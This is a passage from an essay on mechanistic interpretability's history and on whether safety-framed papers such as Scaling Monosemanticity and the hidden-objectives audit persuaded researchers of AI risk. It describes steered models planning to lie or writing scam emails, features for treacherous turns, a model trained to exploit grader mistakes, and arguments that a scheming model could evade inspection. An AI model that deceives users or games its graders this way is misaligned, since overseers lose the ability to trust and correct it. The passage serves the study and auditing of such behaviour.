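Szegedy's paper hadn't warned of AI threats either, but Olah had a worked-out safety case by 2020 and left it out of the article. He gave no reason there. He may have thought it would put readers off, his co-authors may not all have agreed with it, or it may have seemed irrelevant to an essay about how neural networks detect curves and dogs. The article introduced circuits research to a wide audience without openly citing AI threats, so openness about them can't explain any interest the article itself aroused among mainstream researchers.

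Hubinger (2020) recommended the same article to alignment researchers on the day it came out. He included the safety argument and described the article as a big step towards the kind of field Olah wanted. By contrast, the text of Olah's slides for vision researchers doesn't mention safety, although he may have talked about it aloud.

*Zoom In* invited readers to join the project's open chat channel. By the time of Olah's slides, the channel had more than 300 members, with about 20 active and about 10, from several institutions, working on circuits projects. Those are decent numbers for a new and laborious kind of research. Some members may have come from each audience, but Olah gave no breakdown and said nothing in the slides about what members believed.

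### Olah's own concern

If Olah had feared catastrophe before he began to study neural networks, interpretability's best-known advocate would be an example of someone already convinced. The earliest record is sparse. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) contains notes on two general discussions of machine learning, held on 21 March and 28 April that year. The notes list reducing the possible risks of AI among goals that industry might neglect, along with the operations of government and technology for developing countries, but they don't record which of the three raised it. Under Olah's own name, they list three problems: researchers have little incentive to explain their work well, companies are hiring academics away, and many researchers lack the tools for large experiments. By then he had spent at least two years in machine learning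 and was making pictures of what happens inside networks.

Olah said more about his motives in August 2021, in two interviews with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives advice on careers and global problems. In one, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalled a dinner in 2012 or 2013, when he was working on 3D printers, with Amodei, a friend, and Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was sceptical about the printers. The interviewer asked whether Karnofsky had also pitched machine learning, and Olah said "not at all". He was hooked, at about 19, by the fact that neural networks could do things no human knew how to program, and nobody knew how they did them. He said he still wanted to know, partly for safety and partly because it was such a crazy fact about the world.

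In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said he had no very confident view of the safety problem because he had so often been wrong, and that he preferred to study how real systems might be unsafe. But he had recently left OpenAI to help start Anthropic, a company focused on large models and safety. He also said that, at best, his research would let people understand very powerful AI completely enough to be sure it wasn't lying to them or manipulating them.

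According to the records, Olah's curiosity about networks came before his concern about safety, in about 2013. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems* in 2016, and Hubinger described Olah's full safety case in 2019, before *Zoom In* appeared. Olah was therefore already concerned about safety when the circuits community formed around him, but there is no sign that this concern first drew him to the subject.

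There is little evidence that Olah's own research persuaded him of catastrophic risk. He doesn't credit anything he found inside a network with making him worried, and he had known Amodei since before he took up machine learning, so a friend could just as easily have influenced him. His case also doesn't fit well with the idea that interpretability attracted people who were already convinced, unless he was worried earlier than any of these sources show. Even in 2019 he said that he was probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism", and that he found the partial answers beautiful.

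In these records, nobody else from the *Distill* period reports having been converted. Olah stressed in the discussion of Hubinger's post that his ideas came from a wider group around the journal, and that not all of them agreed with him, especially about safety. Some of them may have shared his research interests but not his fear of catastrophe, although someone could also expect a catastrophe and disagree with him about strategy. Ben Pace, who helped to run the forum where the post appeared, wrote that he didn't know why, or even whether, the members of Clarity thought AI would go badly by default. Pace already followed their work closely, so a vision researcher who knew them only from *Distill* would have had even less evidence of their views.

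The lack of testimony is only weak evidence that nobody changed their mind. People writing about curve detectors had no particular reason to say whether the work had frightened them, and Olah described his interviews with other researchers as being about what would make them care about interpretability.

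## The papers that name deception and dangerous features

*Zoom In* left out Olah's safety argument, but two and a half years later he and his new colleagues at Anthropic put a version of it into *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They wanted a way to be confident that a model would never "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate". The abstract offers an explanation of why single neurons respond to unrelated things, some unexpected geometry and a possible link to adversarial examples, but it mentions no threat. Deception and manipulation don't come up until a section on strategy, after the experiments. That section doesn't mention extinction, so readers would still have had to work out how a deceptive model could cause a catastrophe.

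### Superposition in miniature

*Zoom In* had suggested that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Elhage and colleagues set out to produce this effect in networks small enough to understand completely, using invented data. Each input was a list of n numbers, one for each feature, and in most experiments each number was usually zero. The network had to compress the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

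$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Here x is the original list, h is the compressed version and x′ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts W, a grid of numbers, and b, a list of offsets, to minimise the squared difference between x and x′, counting errors on important features more heavily. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature.

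In the simplest case, the network has to store two features in a single number, h. It can store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one (W = [1, −1], with b at zero). If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, then h is 1. The network correctly reconstructs the first feature as 1 and the second as 0, because ReLU turns its value of −1 into 0. The same works in reverse when only the second feature is present. When both are present at full strength, they cancel out and the network loses both. This would work badly for common features, but if each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, they appear together in only one input in 10,000.

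Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Networks could also calculate with features stored this way. Computing an absolute value ordinarily takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons should be enough for 20 features. But when a network with 40 neurons was given 100 features that were rare enough, it learned to compute the absolute values of more than 40 of them.

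The team also tested whether superposition is linked to adversarial robustness. Because stored features overlap slightly, an attacker can disturb one by making small changes to many others. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks. Olah did this work with Catherine Olsson, who had earlier investigated robustness grants for Open Philanthropy. They hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

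A researcher who considers deceptive AI far-fetched can use all of these results. The results explain a puzzle about neurons, and robustness researchers can test the suggested link on larger networks.

### From a list of features to a guarantee

Superposition mattered to Anthropic's team because it was an obstacle to enumerative safety. Their paper credits Nelson Elhage with recognising that enumerative safety could be important, and Dario Amodei with developing the idea further.

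Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note, described the goal as being able to claim that "a model will never lie" or will never manipulate people. The claim has to hold for every input:

$$\text{for all inputs } x:\quad \text{the model does not deliberately deceive anyone when given } x$$

Machine learning researchers usually measure an average over a set of examples, which cannot support such a claim. Mądry's group trained against the worst case, but only among images within a small distance of known ones, while this guarantee has no such limit. Testing every input is impossible, because a prompt of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 could take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms.

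The proposal is to examine the network's parts instead of its inputs. If everything the network represents is a combination of features, a complete list of features would in a sense cover its behaviour even on untried inputs. In a network without superposition, each neuron would represent one feature, so researchers could compile the list by examining the neurons one at a time.

With superposition, neurons no longer correspond one-to-one with features. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars has no single label, and counting neurons doesn't reveal how many features there are. The number could be enormous, because a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition also makes simple comparisons unreliable. Suppose someone collects examples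 of deceptive text, records the network's activity on them, and flags any new input that produces similar activity. If an unrelated feature overlaps with the one for deception, this method can flag text that isn't deceptive.

Elhage and colleagues conceded in a footnote that even a complete list of features would not be enough. It would let researchers say that a model has no feature for deceptive behaviour, but the team expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too. A model that can summarise *Othello*, for example, needs some concept of lying. The team hoped instead to say that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, such as those that determine what the model tells its user. So enumerative safety requires researchers to find every feature, recognise the ones related to deception, and trace what each of those does.

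Olah presented this as highly speculative. He reported no new measurements in the note, and he discussed safety near the end, after long sections on how features group into families and whether different networks learn the same ones. He also admitted that nobody knew how to define a "deliberate" failure, and the guarantee depends on that definition. He thought neural networks contain something beautiful and would be worth studying even if safety were less pressing. He expected researchers who followed their own taste to learn more at this stage than those who worked backwards from safety goals. Someone who rejects the threat can therefore set aside one of his reasons for the research and still accept most of the programme.

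### Unmixing the features

Anthropic's team tried to recover the features from ordinary models after training, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite another network's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time.

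The autoencoder looks at the activity halfway through the model for each token (a word or part of a word). If x now stands for that activity, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where F is the number of features in the dictionary, dᵢ is the direction for feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following quantity small on average:

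$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activity. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The team hoped these penalties would make each direction represent one understandable concept.

The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. Each autoencoder used fewer than 300 features for an average token and explained at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity. The features often had a clear meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

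The dictionaries were still far from complete. In the largest one, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million working features. Claude could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

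This is a serious problem for enumerative safety, because dangerous concepts may be rare. The authors also pointed out that a missing feature does not mean missing information. A model with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State could combine them to represent New York City. By the same logic, it could represent something dangerous with several features that each look harmless.

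### What the dangerous features did

By 2024 the threat had moved into the introduction, where Templeton and colleagues listed features related to lying, power-seeking, "treacherous turns" (pretending to cooperate until it is safe to stop) and making biological weapons, along with more ordinary problems such as biased language and insecure code. To test whether the features affected the model's behaviour, they held some at a fixed value while the model wrote. The table gives examples, with each fixed value shown as a multiple of the highest they had observed for that feature.

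| Feature | Setting | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 times | Wrote a program with a memory error that attackers often exploit |
| Excessive praise | 5 times | Called a user an unmatched genius for "inventing" the phrase "stop and smell the roses" |
| Scam emails | 10 times | Wrote an urgent request for $1,000,000, having refused before |
| Secrecy | 5 times | Planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret |
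| Inner conflict | 2 times | Admitted that it could not really forget a word, having claimed that it would |
| AI assistant | −2 times | Said that it was a person |

In one example, a user asks Claude to forget a word it has just read. The model cannot do this, but by default it says it will. The researchers found that the inner conflict feature was active just before the reply, and when they increased its activation, the model answered truthfully. This shows that researchers can find and correct a false statement by examining and changing the model's internal activity. Calling the original answer deception is harder to justify, since nothing shows that the model gave it in pursuit of a goal.

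These experiments show that the features influence behaviour, but not that Claude was planning to betray anyone. The texts that most strongly activated the treacherous-turn feature included complaints about websites that add advertising once they dominate their market, and about prosecutors who break their promises. The feature for biding one's time responded to film dialogue about revenge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* explains that such features are to be expected in a model whose training data included countless stories about betrayal and killer robots. It distinguishes between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying, and advises readers not to change their view of how dangerous models are merely because the features exist.

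The result most likely to unsettle a reader came when the researchers asked the model questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and looked for features that were active then but not when someone asked about the weather. One represented AI becoming self-aware, escaping human control and threatening humanity's existence. Others concerned ghosts, being trapped, and saying "I'm fine" without meaning it. The researchers suggested an innocent explanation, that a model might use its concept of harmful AI when explaining that it has been trained to be harmless.

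"Scaling Monosemanticity" says it has not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly might be. A reader who doesn't believe in the threat can ignore the alarming features and still use the method, for instance to look for what makes a commercial product write insecure code or flatter its users.

### The case against listing features

Some of the strongest criticism of enumerative safety came from a researcher who already feared catastrophe, nine months before Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that the strategy was "doomed from the start", mainly because a feature is not dangerous by itself. A model with a feature that represents guns may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a gun, which is useful in a system meant to detect weapons.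 He compared searching for dangerous features to judging how dangerous a substance is by looking at its individual atoms.

Segerie argued that the danger lies in what a whole system can do. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, would probably draw on ordinary features for the date, a location and the user's needs, and removing those would make the model less useful. Segerie added that a system could deceive people even if none of its parts were dangerous, because of how the parts interact with one another and with the world. For instance, a model might follow instructions in a book, and searching the model would not reveal those instructions.

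He also quoted Evan Hubinger, who had written up Olah's views in 2019, on a problem with catching deceptive models in advance. A model that would seize power if it could may never think about doing so until the chance arises, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for a jungle. Until then, it might behave well because it has concluded that pleasing its overseers is generally a good way to gain influence. Researchers could examine its activity thoroughly and find no scheme, because the model would not have formed one yet.

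Elhage had already raised part of Segerie's objection in the footnote, and proposed tracing the circuits that involve deception features. This reasonably answers the gun example, since a feature used to recognise guns would have different connections from one used to decide to fire them. It is a weaker answer to the case where every part looks harmless, because researchers would not know which circuits to trace.

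In a comment on Segerie's post, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed with this way of judging new science. He asked readers to imagine someone trying to list the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo having to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought alignment researchers spent too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they wanted and too little time pursuing questions that gave them useful feedback. He thought most machine learning researchers had the opposite fault. But he agreed that interpretability was probably getting too much attention, given Segerie's figures on junior researchers' projects.

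Ngo's reply is a good defence of interpretability research but not of enumerative safety, because research can produce valuable discoveries without providing the guarantee researchers hoped for. His argument also gives no reason to fear AI. A scientist who has never worried about extinction could accept everything he says about electricity and Galileo, and take up interpretability for that reason.

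Segerie later reviewed his own post and withdrew some of it. He had been surprised by how well sparse autoencoders worked, said he had been too confident, and allowed that listing features might one day be feasible. He still thought that nobody knew how to turn a list into a safety argument. One of his examples was a model with a hidden trigger, like the one that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. If researchers trained an autoencoder only on the model's activity when the trigger was absent, he expected that no feature for deception would appear. (Broader doubts about sparse autoencoders came later.)

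Neither man treated the weakness of a safety method as a reason to worry less about AI. Segerie argued for moving effort from interpretability to policy, coordination and tests of models' behaviour, and he later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety. His actions are consistent with wanting to prevent a catastrophe and thinking interpretability was a poor way to do it, but they don't show what first made him concerned.

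### A goal that researchers planted

Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* names the threat in its title. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high scores from the automatic graders that developers use in training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed mistakes, including one claim that graders gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model also learned to exploit some mistakes that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit.

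Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model without knowing its objective. The three that succeeded could examine the model's internal activity and search its training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed. The exercise was a much larger version of the auditing game Olah's team had played with image classifiers.

The study provides better evidence about detection than the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, because the researchers knew the right answer and the teams did not. Four teams are too few to show how often an audit would succeed, and access to the training data makes it hard to credit interpretability alone. The hidden objective also left traces in documents that the teams could search for, while a goal that developed by accident might not leave such obvious traces. A company unconcerned about catastrophic risk could still use such an audit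 to check whether a model it plans to sell has learned to score well with its graders in ways that harm customers.

### What should move a sceptic

Researchers cite a threat to explain why they did the work. Their results are evidence for the threat only if they would have been less likely without a real threat. The deception features are almost no evidence by this standard, because a harmless model trained on millions of novels and news reports would have a concept of betrayal, just as a dangerous one would. When researchers made the secrecy feature five times stronger than its highest observed value, the model produced a dishonest plan. This shows what the feature does, but the researchers caused the plan themselves.

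Similarly, because Marks and co-authors planted the objective, finding it cannot show that such objectives arise on their own. The result is still relevant to two narrower doubts. Some sceptics may think a model with an unwanted goal would reveal it in conversation, and the fourth team's failure to find the objective is slight evidence against that. Others may doubt that a model could apply a goal to situations outside its training, but this model exploited mistakes it had not been trained to exploit, which should be some evidence that it could.

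None of these papers gives a sceptic who thinks ordinary training won't produce scheming models a reason to change their mind. An audit would do so if it found an unintended goal in a normally trained model and researchers then showed that the model acted on it. Even then, the claim that one bad goal could lead to human extinction would need a separate argument. Successful audits might also make some readers less worried, since researchers may be able to fix a danger they can detect.

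A reader who sees that a language model has a feature for AI threatening humanity may still be alarmed, whatever the authors advise. That reader would count as a convert, even though the authors thought the evidence should not change anyone's estimate of the danger.

### How later work states its purpose

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often interpretability papers cite catastrophic risk. Six responses to this line of research suggest how much the stated purpose can vary, but they are too few and too loosely chosen to show how common each purpose is.

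*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, describes ways to strengthen concepts such as honesty and harmlessness inside a model, which it suggests could make the model safer.

Two other papers use the toy networks to study questions that don't involve deception. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses them to study how networks' performance changes with size. In its experiments on networks with 1,000 features, the more frequent features tended to be better represented. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) compares pairs of small networks that start from different random numbers and so pack their features differently. Sparse autoencoders mostly recovered the original features from both. "Alignment" in that title means similarity between networks' representations, so a keyword search for safety papers would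 include it by mistake. A researcher could study either paper's question with or without fearing catastrophe.

The remaining three appeared alongside *Toy Models of Superposition*, because Elhage and colleagues had invited other researchers to comment. Kshitij Sachan of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Tom McGrath of DeepMind, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI had all replicated some of the experiments. McGrath added a mathematical result and called the paper an important contribution to the theory of how networks represent information. Wu and Mossing praised it as simple, elegant and possibly very important for training more interpretable models. None of the three comments mentions deception, manipulation or catastrophe. Wu and Mossing were on OpenAI's alignment team, but someone who read only their comment could have thought their interest in the method was purely scientific.

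## Courses, hackathons and fellowships: who arrived, and with what beliefs

By 2025 hundreds of people worked on mechanistic interpretability, up from a handful five years earlier, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda that July for 80,000 Hours. Nanda runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and helped build much of the route newcomers took into the field. From about 2022 he wrote free beginners' guides and lists of open problems. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a full-time course in London lasting five or six weeks, drew on his teaching material. Apart Research ran hackathons, short events where participants carry out a small research project. MATS, the fellowship that Saphra and Wiegreffe named as a key way in, paired newcomers with experienced mentors. According to MATS, Nanda alone has worked with about 60 of its scholars.

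Anyone could use the guides without giving a reason. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda advises beginners to start with tiny two-week projects instead of reading 20 papers first, and tells them that basic linear algebra is enough mathematics.

### Who the programmes wanted

The programmes that chose their participants looked for people who already cared about AI safety. For its seventh course, in January and February 2026, ARENA judged applicants mainly on technical ability and on how likely they were to work on AI safety rather than on AI in general. It advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety Slack channels and its own mailing list to reach people who already knew something about the subject. ARENA selected 34 of about 370 applicants.

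In 2023 MATS tried to reach a wider audience by advertising on Twitter and on the channels of Rob Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, but it reported no great influx from either. It also advertised to AI safety student groups. About 10% of its scholars were postdoctoral researchers, and MATS wanted more, but it relied on the AI safety community to reach senior people and thought the community was failing to do so. Few established machine learning researchers, whose beliefs matter most to this question, were likely to join through MATS.

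MATS now tells applicants that the strongest candidates show "clear mission alignment". In 2026 it also asked them to rank AI risks, and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares the scores of 2,199 applicants with their application results. Of the fifth of applicants with the highest scores, 15.1% made at least one mentor's list of preferred candidates, compared with 3.8% of the fifth with the lowest scores. The analysis is unsigned, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

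A high score doesn't prove that an applicant feared a catastrophe, since people can learn the expected order from a forum. The best-informed applicants may also have been the best researchers. Judging by the percentages, about 40 of the roughly 190 people on the lists still came from the two lowest-scoring fifths. Their views of the risks differed from the organisers', though they weren't necessarily less worried. It would be useful to ask those who joined the same question again after a year. Nanda selects his scholars through a separate process (MATS, 2026), so the score may have mattered less for them.

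In its 2025 call for applications, MATS said that each admitted scholar would write a research plan describing a threat model or risk factor and how the research would help. A scholar may therefore name a threat only because the fellowship requires it.

### What Segerie counted

Interpretability was extremely popular with people who joined these courses, hackathons and fellowships. In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reported in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of that summer's ARENA course were on interpretability. He also reported that Apart's interpretability hackathons tended to attract 3.12 times as many participants as its hackathons on other subjects, such as safety benchmarks. MATS's interpretability streams were among the hardest to get into, and he worried that rejected applicants lost motivation.

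Segerie argued that too many junior researchers chose interpretability over other safety work, and his figures support him: 14 of the 16 projects were on interpretability. The figures are much weaker evidence that interpretability persuades anyone of catastrophic risk. The projects came from people who had already joined a course meant to prepare them for alignment research, and the count could have been the same whether all or none of them feared a catastrophe when they arrived.

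Good teaching explains some of interpretability's popularity. O'Rourke and McDougall, who ran that course, devoted eight days to language models and interpretability and seven to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it). One extra day can hardly explain 14 projects out of 16. But participants gave the structure of the interpretability material a median of 9 out of 10, and that of the reinforcement learning material only 6. O'Rourke and McDougall had tested the later parts of the course on fewer people. They thought interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because programmes like theirs had produced so much material on it. Interpretability research also gives quick feedback and needs little computing power.

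The hackathon figure is slightly more promising as a sign of conversion, because hackathons are easier to join than a selective course. Suppose a hackathon on another subject attracts 50 people and one on interpretability attracts 156. The additional 106 may be people from the safety community who skip the other events, or outsiders who have never thought about AI risk. The event could have converted many of them only if they were outsiders.

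By November 2025, Apart Research had counted more than 5,000 participants at 45 hackathons, and 485 research reports. These totals don't measure what participants believed. Apart also lets partners commission events, and at least one such project tested tools from Goodfire, an interpretability company. A programmer could join an event like that just to try the software.

### The honeypot

Segerie described interpretability as a honeypot for junior researchers. He used it in his teaching because it was an engaging introduction to AI research, but he thought most of the people it attracted should then move to other safety work. Wiblin, summarizing his interview with Nanda, called interpretability "an enormous nerd snipe" (a puzzle technical people find hard to leave alone) and reported Nanda's view that it is probably too popular compared with other alignment research.

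Neither of them claimed that the puzzle makes people fear a catastrophe, but one could plausibly argue from the honeypot that it does. A physics student might download some exercises because she wants to know how a network copies a pattern in text. She gets an answer in an afternoon on an ordinary computer, but finds that nobody can explain most of what the same network does. She joins an online study group, then a course, and soon has lunch every day with people who think that understanding so little about a far more capable system could be fatal. A year earlier she would have walked out of a lecture on extinction, but now she can follow the technical part of the argument, and she likes and respects the people who believe it.

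She would be a convert, and she would not have become one without interpretability. But the papers that openly cite AI threats would deserve little of the credit, because the puzzle would have attracted her just as well if it had been described neutrally, and her colleagues did most of the persuading. If this is how conversion usually happens, surveys that ask people which paper changed their mind will miss it.

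There are a few signs that researchers could be persuaded of catastrophic risk this way. Segerie quotes another forum user's view that interpretability gives people "a non-technical story for how alignment affects their lives". Participants in ARENA's 2026 course liked talking over lunch to people who worked on AI safety, and one wrote that the more time they spent in the field, the more confident they felt that it was the most important area they could work in. That participant probably already believed this to some degree when they arrived.

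Segerie's account of his own path fits selection better than persuasion. He recalled wondering how to "recycle" his background in mathematics and machine learning, and turning to interpretability without asking many questions. He presents this as an example of how people start alignment research, so the story appears to begin after he had decided to work on safety. He reported the same pattern among students finishing the last three ML4Good bootcamps, AI safety courses run by his organisation, EffiSciences. He said they all started out interested in interpretability, but by then they had already taken a safety course.

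The honeypot argument also depends on people arriving without much concern, and ARENA and MATS tried not to admit such people. It would work better for the guides, the hackathons and the course material that ARENA put online. O'Rourke and McDougall wrote in 2023 that many people had studied this material remotely and that its Slack group had more than 300 members. An unconcerned machine learning engineer could easily have been one of them, but the figure doesn't measure how many members were unconcerned or whether any of those changed their minds.

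Nanda hoped that interpretability would change some minds. He once listed 20 ways it might help, and Segerie answers nearly all of them. One was that finding a real case of a misaligned goal inside a model would make it easier to convince sceptics and perhaps get more people to work on the problem. Another was Olah's old hope that partial understanding would make researchers uneasy about what they still didn't understand. Segerie thought the opposite was probably happening, and that people were fascinated by interpretability but went on making AI more capable at large companies. He suspected that *Distill* had attracted people to machine learning in this way. He offered no figures, but if he was right, interpretability attracted a good deal of interest without making people concerned about AI risk.

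Pay and prestige may also draw people to interpretability. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a short, polemical forum post, argues that companies can use interpretability to build better products, and that many training programmes prepare people for well-paid, prestigious jobs. It compares interpretability researchers to rocket scientists who could think of themselves as exploring space while developing missile technology. On this view, researchers may sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe and still choose their subject because it leads to a good job. The post presents no data on why people chose interpretability, and its author later acknowledged other explanations from commenters, including that interpretability is good training for ordinary machine learning work.

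### What the programmes' own surveys measured

ARENA and MATS have surveyed their participants several times. Richards reported a 2024 survey of people from the first four MATS programmes, and another part of the unsigned analysis gives MATS data from a survey in the third quarter of 2025. For each survey, the table shows the question that comes closest to measuring beliefs about risk.

| Survey | Who answered | Closest question | Result |
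|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, 2023 (O'Rourke and McDougall) | 16, after the course | Are you more confident that you are a good fit for alignment? | 12 agreed, 3 were neutral, 1 disagreed |
| ARENA, 2026 (ARENA) | All 29, before and after | How confident are you that AI safety is the right field for you? | Average rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 |
| MATS alumni, 2024 (Richards) | 72, a response rate of 46% | What is your current work? | 78% alignment, 1.4% AI capabilities |
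| MATS alumni, 2025 (MATS) | 123 volunteers | How did MATS help you? | Skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) |

None of these questions is about how likely a catastrophe is. The 2026 ARENA survey is the only one here in which the same people answered the same question before and after. Their average rose by 0.4 points, as it would if about 12 of the 29 had gone up one point and the rest had not changed. They may have become more confident simply because they could do the exercises or enjoyed the company. Their average also started at 8.3, which left little room for anyone to discover an interest in AI safety.

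The same survey contains better evidence about the order of events. Before the course, participants rated their interpretability skill at only 3.7 out of 10 on average, but were already confident that they belonged in AI safety. Afterwards they rated it at 7.0, and 15 of the 29 named interpretability as their favourite part. So most of them seem to have committed to safety before they learned interpretability, as we would expect if the field attracted people who were already convinced. An interpretability paper could still have alarmed some of them years earlier, since research can persuade people who don't know how to do it.

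ARENA's participants included seven software engineers, seven current or recent doctoral students in technical subjects, and three people who already did AI safety research. One participant worked on growing the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a major risk. Some said the course was the first place where they hadn't felt alone in their interest in AI safety. They had evidently become interested without friends who shared that interest, perhaps by reading, but ARENA doesn't report what they had read.

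MATS's scholars were also mostly early in their careers. Of the 63 in the winter of 2023–24, 48% were studying for a degree and 10% had a PhD, according to MATS. MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that many successful fellows had come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies. A physicist who enters AI safety this way adds to the number of worried interpretability researchers, but is not a mainstream machine learning researcher who was persuaded. After the 2023–24 winter programme, MATS planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" in its research, so some scholars may have worked on interpretability because that was what the mentors offered.

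The programmes asked participants little about what they would have believed otherwise. ARENA asked how long it would have taken them to learn the same material alone, and the average answer was 9.4 weeks. This measures how much the course sped up their training, on the assumption that they wanted the training. Some MATS alumni claimed a larger effect, including one who told MATS that Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, would not exist without the fellowship. But someone who founds a safety organisation after a fellowship may have wanted to do so for years and needed only colleagues and a mentor.

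The high share of MATS alumni in alignment work also depends on who answered. About 56 of the 72 respondents reported working on alignment, out of an implied total of about 157 alumni. The true share was 36% if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, and 90% if all of them did. Even 90% would fit both explanations, because if the programme picked people who were already committed, most of them would be expected to stay.

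### Publishing to attract outsiders

Training programmes mostly reach people who are looking for them, while a conference paper can reach a researcher who has never heard of alignment. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described publication as a form of movement building. They argued that if interpretability papers regularly appeared at machine learning conferences, people outside alignment would be more likely to notice the field and become interested. They thought interpretability was especially suitable for academic publication because it was less speculative than other safety work and overlapped with established fields.

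Hobbhahn and Chan worried mainly that the same papers could help people build more powerful AI. Two papers on improving models had cited Anthropic's research on induction heads (parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern) as a core motivation. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote that most people in machine learning do not care about alignment, so most readers of a widely circulated paper would be more interested in making models better. They suggested showing the riskiest findings only to a few trusted people and publishing the rest widely.

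Hobbhahn and Chan collected other researchers' opinions, and Nanda's was among the most enthusiastic about growing the field. He wanted "a large and thriving field" with significant effort from academia and from outside the alignment community, and accepted that this meant including people excited about making AI more capable. He didn't ask them to share his concerns. He cared more that the field value rigorous understanding of models over improving a score, and said he would be sad if pushing hard to make models better became the way to earn status in it.

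An academic at the University of Melbourne, commenting on the post, said that if colleagues who published at the big machine learning conferences took up alignment or interpretability, it would be because the work was intrinsically interesting or likely to be high status. They would also gravitate towards topics that helped make AI more capable. The commenter still favoured recruiting academics and their students aggressively, since they were going to publish something anyway. The commenter wanted more alignment research and saw no need to wait for colleagues to worry about AI risk before recruiting them.

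Another commenter objected that seeking prestige from people who work on AI capabilities was "drinking from a poisoned well", because those people would give the most credit to whatever helped them most. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, also wanted a large interpretability community. But he would have preferred its members to share their research only with one another until people understood intelligence well enough to use the results wisely. Mainstream researchers would then have had very little interpretability work to read or be persuaded by.

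## Academic language researchers who adopted the mechanistic label

Some researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were studying the insides of language models before people worried about AI catastrophe took up the subject. They were therefore among the mainstream researchers with most reason to read interpretability papers. Their interest came from questions about language, such as how a network keeps track of grammar, and they could judge the new papers on technical grounds. Many of them later began to call their own work mechanistic interpretability. If papers that cite AI threats persuade mainstream researchers of catastrophic risk, some of the people persuaded should be in this group.

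The fullest account of what happened is *Mechanistic?*, a 2024 essay by Saphra and Wiegreffe. Both had published in the older NLP community, and they thank people from both sides, including Olah and Nanda, for comments. They took part in the events they describe, relied partly on social media posts, and did not survey anyone about catastrophic risk.

### Two communities

By 2016 NLP researchers were publishing studies of how networks represent grammar, but many had trouble finding an audience. The BlackboxNLP workshop, first held in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. The subject was well established in NLP before Olah's team turned to language models in 2021.

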